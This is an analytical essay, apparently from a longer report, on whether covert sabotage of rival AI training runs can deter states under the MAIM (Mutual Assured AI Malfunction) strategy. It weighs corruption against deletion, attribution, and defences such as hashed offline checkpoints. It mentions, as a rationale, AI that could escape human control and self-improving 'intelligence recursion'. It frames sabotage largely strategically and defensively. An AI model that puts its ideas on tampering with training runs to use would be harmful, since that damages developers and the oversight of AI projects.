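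Saving checkpoints more often does not make up for late detection. Aupy and colleagues found that the checkpoint interval that minimises lost time is essentially the same however late errors are detected, because the detection delay adds the same amount of lost time at any interval. They propose checking the state immediately before saving certain checkpoints. If the check is reliable, those checkpoints are always safe to return to, so the developer never has to restart from the beginning. A developer could apply this to offline copies by replaying a short stretch of training and running behavioural tests before making each copy, though neither would catch every kind of tampering.

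Keeping copies longer helps most against corruption, because the developer may need a copy from before the damage began. It also helps after a deletion if the newest copy is unreadable. The developer needs to keep logs for as long as the copies. Kutscher warns that the standard 90 days of logs cannot show how an intruder got in 400 days ago, and without that information a developer may not know which copies to suspect.

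Backups also need protection from whoever attacks the main network. Kutscher recommends keeping them separate from the company's ordinary login system, on write-once storage. NIST (2026) asks operators of industrial systems to protect backup media from unauthorised modification as well as destruction.

Finally, someone has to test the copies. *CP-9 System Backup*, a standard security control, calls for organisations to restore a sample of their backups during contingency tests. If 4 of 13 weekly copies were damaged, testing three at random would have a 71% chance of finding at least one damaged copy. A restore test that includes measuring the model's loss and training for a few steps can also find damage that hashes miss.

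## Whether covert sabotage can deter

Secretly damaging a rival's training run may delay it by days or weeks, but Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to persuade states not to bid for AI dominance at all. Deterrence depends on what a rival believes when it decides whether to go ahead. Corruption has to stay secret to cause a long delay, and that secrecy makes it hard to deter anyone.

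### Punishment, denial and prevention

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as attaching disadvantages to an action to make it less attractive. Punishment means threatening harm separate from the action itself, such as economic sanctions in response to an invasion, so that a state would end up worse off even if it succeeded. Denial means convincing the state that it will probably fail, for example by arming the country it wants to invade. Prevention makes the action fail, whether or not the state expected it to.

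A simple sum shows the difference. Suppose a state puts the chance that its AI project will succeed at *p*, values success at *V* and expects the project to cost *C*. The project is worth starting if

*p* × *V* > *C*

Punishment adds to *C*, and denial lowers the state's estimate of *p*. Prevention lowers the true chance of success without changing that estimate, so the state starts the project and then fails.

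If *p* is 50%, *V* is 100 and *C* is 20, all invented figures, the expected gain is 50. That exceeds *C*, so the state goes ahead. To deter it by denial alone, a rival must push the state's estimate of *p* below 20%, which means convincing the state that sabotage would defeat more than 60% of the projects that would otherwise succeed. If success is worth 1,000 because it might bring global dominance, that share rises to 96%. Sabotage from which the state expects to recover within a week hardly lowers *p*.

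By these definitions, threatening to sabotage an AI project is denial, and threatening to attack something else in response is punishment. Silent corruption that the victim never suspects can only be prevention.

Developers can also use denial against saboteurs. Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argues that punishment-based ideas borrowed from nuclear deterrence fit cyberspace badly and that denial works better. For an AI developer, denial would mean hash checks and offline copies good enough to make sabotage look pointless.

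### Five conditions for a deterrent threat

In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account of coercion, as Vićić and colleagues summarise it, the target must know that it is being harmed because of something it does, and that the harm will end if it stops. MIRI's checklist adds that the target must believe the other side is able and willing to act. A warning must also leave the threat intact, which is especially hard with cyber weapons. The table shows how well both kinds of attack meet these conditions.

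| The rival must | Silent corruption | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Know of the threat | Only if the attacker announces it, because the act itself is hidden | One deletion is enough to show it |
| Believe that the attacker can do it | Hard to prove without revealing how | A deletion proves that the attacker had access |
| Link the harm to its own conduct | Unlikely, because the harm resembles an accident | Likely if a demand comes with it |
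| Expect restraint if it complies | Cannot tell whether the sabotage has stopped | Can see that the deletions have stopped |
| Be unable to remove the weakness | Hash checks and older copies remove much of it | Offline copies remove much of it |

Deletion does better on four of the five conditions, mainly because the victim can see it. Neither does well on the last.

Silent corruption also makes the fourth condition hard to meet. Suppose a state cancels the project its rival objects to but keeps training ordinary models. Some of those runs will still go wrong, since large clusters produce hardware errors every week or so. The state cannot tell whether the rival has stopped the sabotage, so it has less reason to keep complying. Encrypting the files meets this condition better than either deletion or corruption, because the attacker can hand over the key. Vićić and colleagues cite Jun (2021)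 on ransomware as a case where the attack itself makes both the threat and the terms clear.

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) examines how far Schelling's logic applies to cyber operations. According to Vićić and colleagues, it largely concludes that coercion is less likely to work in cyberspace because cyberattacks depart from Schelling's conditions. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, 2018) supports this with statistical evidence that disruption, espionage and degradation all usually failed to win political concessions.

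That evidence bears only indirectly on deterrence, because a concession is a visible change of course, while a deterred state does nothing. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a country that threatens a nuclear response to any attack on its infrastructure. If no attack comes, there is often no way to know whether the threat worked or nobody had planned an attack. Valeriano's figures are therefore good evidence that cyber operations rarely force states to back down, but weaker evidence that they never deter anyone.

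### Why revealing a cyber weapon weakens it

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why the last condition in the table is so hard to meet. Nuclear weapons deter well partly because their owners can show them off. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their bases. This did little to weaken the threat, since an enemy who knows about a missile still cannot reliably stop it. A cyber weapon depends on a weakness that the target has not noticed, so revealing the weapon could let the target fix the weakness. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but within weeks of its discovery, software companies had patched the flaws it used.

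A state that threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to be believed also tells the target what to fix, but the target cannot distinguish a vague threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber operations are much better for "winning than warning".

Even a vague warning that a foreign agency can rewrite a developer's checkpoints may weaken the threat, if it frightens the developer into protecting them. The developer does not need to know how the agency would do it. It can compare every file with a hash stored elsewhere, make more frequent offline copies and restore any file that fails the check, and these measures work against many routes of attack. By contrast, a developer that knows a missile could hit its data centre has no easy way to protect the building.

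Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, since some weaknesses, such as implants in hard-to-reach hardware, take so long to repair that an attacker could reveal one and still use it. A threat involving recruited insiders might last for similar reasons. A developer told that two of its engineers work for a foreign government cannot fix the problem quickly, and the search for them could itself do harm. But the developer can still check its files without knowing who the insiders are, and a state with no insiders could make the same claim.

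### Public threats with secret means

One answer to the dilemma is to make the threat public but keep the method secret. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of MAIM, argues that ambiguity can help. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could meet a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid.

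This example supports being ambiguous about what would trigger a response. It does not show that a state can deter with means that nobody has seen, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay make this point about American cyber policy in general, arguing that vague warnings are credible because they are backed by military forces that remain effective after they are revealed. A vague threat to corrupt a rival's weights has no such backing unless the state is also willing to do something more visible.

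Reputation can supply some of the missing credibility. Gartzke and Lindsay think the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks of NSA documents probably made other countries warier of American hackers. But the US government intended neither disclosure, and US officials objected strongly because the disclosures ruined methods that had taken years to develop.

A state can also give up one cyber weapon to convince a rival that it has others. An article in War on the Rocks calls this "burning vulnerabilities". The state privately tells its rival's leaders what it wants and describes a flaw in their systems that they had not discovered. They can fix that flaw, but they have reason to think the state knows of others at least as serious. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that giving up an expensive weapon shows resolve, and that the choice of weapon indicates how much the state cares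 about the dispute, but it says many problems with cyber coercion remain.

Burning a vulnerability would work less well against a developer with good backups. Fixing many separate flaws is slow, but a single system of independent hashes and offline copies limits the damage from all of them. The rival may also misread the message. According to another article in War on the Rocks, an intrusion may serve espionage, preparation for a later attack, signalling or an attack about to begin, and states often cannot tell which. A state that proves it has read a rival's checkpoints has not proved that it could change them, and the rival may conclude that the aim was to steal them.

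Private signalling has a longer history outside cyberspace. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* disputes the common view that adversaries learn nothing from secret action. It cites President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a case where a leader used covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that secret bombing can carry a message, but reply that it works because the target cannot stop the aircraft just by knowing about the bombing. More fundamentally, the victim of silent corruption does not know that an attack is happening, as people bombed in secret do. A saboteur could privately claim responsibility to the developer's government, but that would end the secrecy that allowed the damage to continue.

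If attacks are repeated, the target might work out what prompts them without being told. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) in which nobody claims responsibility, but the target learns to connect the attacks with its own behaviour because they consistently follow it, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. This works only if the target notices each attack. A developer that starts three forbidden projects and loses the files each time might see the connection, but one whose three models turn out slightly worse than expected probably would not.

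### Pressure on a rival that suspects nothing

Hidden sabotage can influence a rival's decision without any threat of sabotage, as in the model by Vićić and colleagues in which secretly worsened results make a sanctioned state doubt its project. Their formulas show how much depends on what the state suspects. Suppose that sanctions would cost the state 30% of what success is worth, and that sabotage halves the project's apparent chance of success. If sabotage were impossible, the state would give up any project with less than a 30% chance. With sabotage possible, the limits are:

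| State's belief that its rival can and would sabotage | If sabotaged, gives up when the true chance is below | If not sabotaged, gives up when the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

When the state has little suspicion of sabotage, sabotage makes it abandon projects that were more likely than not to succeed. Sabotage has almost no such effect when the state is nearly sure it is happening, and if the rival then does not sabotage the projects, the state continues some it would otherwise have dropped.

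A state would therefore struggle to use the same capability for both purposes, because distorting a rival's view of its own progress works best if the rival thinks sabotage unlikely, while deterrence requires the rival to think it likely. The model leaves out real damage to the project, so it cannot show how far fear of failure would offset the boldness in the right-hand column. Moreover, the rival in the model gives up because of sanctions, which it can see and expects to avoid by complying, and the sabotage only makes the project seem less worthwhile.

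### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual deterrence already exists in rough form. They write that no superpower would wait while a rival built an AI that could dominate it or escape human control, so every state with such a project must expect others to disable it. They compare this to the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War and hope that the deterrence will postpone superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

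They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, a ranking from mild to severe:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, communications and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs and making GPUs fail more often.
3. Overt sabotage, which includes deleting code and cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
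4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Corruption is thus on the second rung of the ladder and deletion on the third. A state would move from the second to the third "when subtlety proves too constraining". Deletion ranks as the more serious step because it is visible, not because it necessarily delays the victim longer.

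Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear and their readiness to use it common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This is hard to combine with the secrecy they also value in covert sabotage. Because the results of a training run are hard to predict, some attacks could severely disrupt a project while leaving few signs of intrusion.

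Secrecy and deterrence do not strictly contradict each other. A shop can announce that it employs plain-clothes detectives without saying who they are. But the announcement deters thieves because the detectives sometimes catch a thief in public. If every act of sabotage passes for an accident, rivals have no evidence of the capability behind the public threat and would have to take it on trust.

Their wider strategy also weakens covert sabotage as a deterrent. They want AI companies to improve information security to keep weights away from terrorists and criminals, and much of what stops a thief from reading a file also stops a saboteur from rewriting it. They propose that states agree not to fortify data centres, by analogy with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja make a narrower request, that states avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.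 Hashing checkpoints would hardly count as one, and developers have other reasons to do it.

If covert sabotage stops working, deterrence has to rely on more escalatory measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour this kind of deterrence over a race, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that it would then depend entirely on missiles, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

### What MAIM's critics dispute

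Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. The victim of a nuclear launch knows that it happened and who did it, and can almost certainly hit back. AI progress is gradual, may go unseen and has no obvious point at which a rival should respond. MIRI adds that a foreign government would have to judge capabilities that even developers cannot predict.

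*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how arms inspectors solved a similar problem for missiles. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement reveals what an AI system will be able to do.

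Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM names one clear trigger, an "intelligence recursion," in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human involvement. MIRI objects that waiting until then would be very late, because the process might move too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months or years, and they expect talks and inspections to make earlier triggers possible. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by making threats but would need the inspections to know when to carry out those threats.

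The dispute about potency matters more for corrupted weights. MIRI argues that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a developer whose training is sabotaged loses some progress but can continue. It thinks such a delay is unlikely to deter when the prize is world domination. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a larger prize meant that only near-certain failure would deter. But MIRI also notes that leaders often dislike risk and might give up a project that seemed likely to fail, even if the expected payoff favoured going ahead.

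Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a successful attack. If sabotage threatens nothing worse, the state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that compliance need not mean giving up everything. If rivals threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, a developer can avoid the threat by choosing others. This works only if the developer knows which methods attract sabotage. A developer would know this from an open threat to delete the files of any project that automates its own research, but would not learn it from silent damage to whichever runs the saboteur happened to reach.

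A state may also be able to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might judge an attack on an American AI project too dangerous. This affects overt attacks most, because a saboteur who expects to stay unidentified has less reason to fear retaliation. Corruption therefore has an advantage for a state that wants to cause delay, but not for one that wants the victim to know who is making the demand.

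The critics also doubt that states would risk a conflict over something that still looks like ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that policymakers take superintelligence seriously enough for preventive war and call it unclear whether cyberattacks "would do the job". Yet they think a state might, like the United States in the Cuban missile crisis, risk even nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

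Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison with nuclear weapons on attribution because MAIM works by pre-emption. States disable a dangerous project because it threatens them, not to avenge an earlier attack, so they do not need to know who attacked whom. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can trace its source.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right in principle that sabotage can deter by denial. A developer that expects three out of four of its runs to fail has reason to stop, whoever is responsible. But the sabotage has to succeed often, and the developer has to know that it is sabotage. If it blames its hardware, it will buy better hardware and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival can learn from early, limited attacks that it has crossed a line. It can't learn this from an attack that it mistakes for an accident.

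### Accident or attack

A worked example shows how easily a developer could get this wrong. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, it puts the odds that an unexplained training failure is sabotage rather than an accident at 1 to 100. It then finds something suspicious, such as damage confined to its most important project, which is five times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by five:

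1 to 100 becomes 5 to 100, and 5 / (5 + 100) = 4.8%

The probability of sabotage is still under 5% after the developer sees the clue. Out of 10,100 failures, 100 would be sabotage and 10,000 would be accidents. If the clue appears in half of the sabotage cases and a tenth of the accidents, the developer sees it 1,050 times, and 1,000 of those are accidents.

The result depends on the starting odds as much as on the evidence:

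| Starting odds of sabotage to accident | Evidence 5 times likelier under sabotage | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 to 100 | 4.8% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 to 10 | 33% | 91% | 99% |

Several weak clues can together make sabotage more likely than not. Three independent clues, each five times more likely with sabotage than without it, raise the odds of sabotage from 1:100 to 125:100, a probability of about 56%. But clues are often related. Damage limited to one project and damage limited to one storage system count as a single clue if that project is the only one using the system.

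A slightly disappointing model rarely comes with evidence in the right-hand columns. Deletion often does, because someone had to issue the command, and there are few innocent reasons for an unfamiliar account to delete every checkpoint and then the logs. An altered file can also be strong evidence if the developer has an independent hash and a record of who had access. The developer then knows that somebody may have tampered with the file, but not necessarily who did it. A foreign rival is only one suspect, as the ByteDance intern case shows.

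*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) distinguishes false alarms, undetected attacks and attacks blamed on the wrong party, and gives real examples. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the United States discovered intruders in its military networks and at first blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate, and found a room of servers the attackers had used as a relay. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. In 2008, the Pentagon found a worm on its computers and banned USB drives for years. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency was responsible, but some analysts think the worm may have arrived by accident.

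If a developer's government mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing. In the model Baliga and colleagues use, a government should retaliate if guilt is probable enough to justify the risk of hitting an innocent party. If the probability of guilt is 4.8%, the benefit of a justified response would have to be at least 20 times the harm of a mistaken one. The same mistake can also destroy a successful agreement, because a government that has complied with a rival's demands and then suffers an ordinary hardware fault may conclude that the rival cheated.

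The opposite mistake is to read an attack as an accident, as the Iranians reportedly did during Stuxnet. This is ideal for a saboteur who wants only delay, but a failure for one who wants to send a warning. That saboteur may see the rival carry on, mistake this for defiance, and escalate. The rival then experiences the next attack as the first, without the gradual warning that escalating in steps should have given.

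No threshold for calling a failure sabotage avoids both false alarms and missed attacks. A developer that treats every failure with the five-to-one clue as sabotage will be wrong 20 times out of 21. If it waits until sabotage is more likely than not, it will miss every attack that leaves only that clue.

If a rival announces that it will sabotage certain projects, a developer running one of them might reasonably raise its starting odds of sabotage from 1:100 to 1:10. The same weak clue would then bring the probability of sabotage to 33%. The developer will recognise more real attacks, which deterrence requires, but it will also suspect sabotage in more ordinary failures, even though its hardware is no less reliable than before. The clear escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues call for would therefore reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms, unless developers also get better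 at finding the causes of accidents.

Better detection usually strengthens deterrence, but not always. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens it. Detecting more attacks can weaken it if the newly detected ones are hard to trace, because a government unsure whom to blame becomes reluctant to retaliate against anyone. They also find that attackers can hide behind one another, because when one country becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and the others have less reason to fear retaliation. In 2018, according to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea.

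For an AI developer, this favours checks that help identify the cause of a problem as well as detect it. Replaying a suspicious stretch of training can show that a particular GPU is defective, which removes a false alarm. A test that shows only that a model is slightly worse than it should be may just add to the number of unexplained incidents.

### Delay without deterrence

Covert sabotage may well slow a rival without deterring it. MIRI describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides continued, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. A few games among people who already think about these scenarios are limited evidence of what governments would do,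 but they illustrate how routine sabotage can slow projects without changing anyone's decision to continue.

The size of the likely delay supports the same conclusion. In the worked case from the previous section, deleting the checkpoints on a cluster delayed the developer by 4.5 days. An attacker would have to do that 20 times to double the length of a 90-day run, and each attempt would give the developer another chance to find out how the attacker was getting in.

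Even a short delay can matter in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a country that expected to catch up might gain a lot by slowing the leader for a few weeks at the right moment. But this gives the country a reason to carry out sabotage, not to threaten it, because a threat would prompt the leader to check its files, and the country would lose the delay it wanted.

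Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race on, because the rival would have to spend money and effort protecting itself. That is a fair reason to expect some delay, but a weaker reason to expect deterrence, since a rival that pays for better protection has decided to continue, and the protection makes the next threat less credible.

Showing that sabotage deters would require evidence that a rival government cancelled or changed an AI project because it expected sabotage, and not because of cost, safety worries or technical failure. A damaged training run would show only that someone had gained access to it, even if the damage caused a long delay. MIRI observed in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, states did not yet seem to be threatening or sabotaging one another's AI progress.
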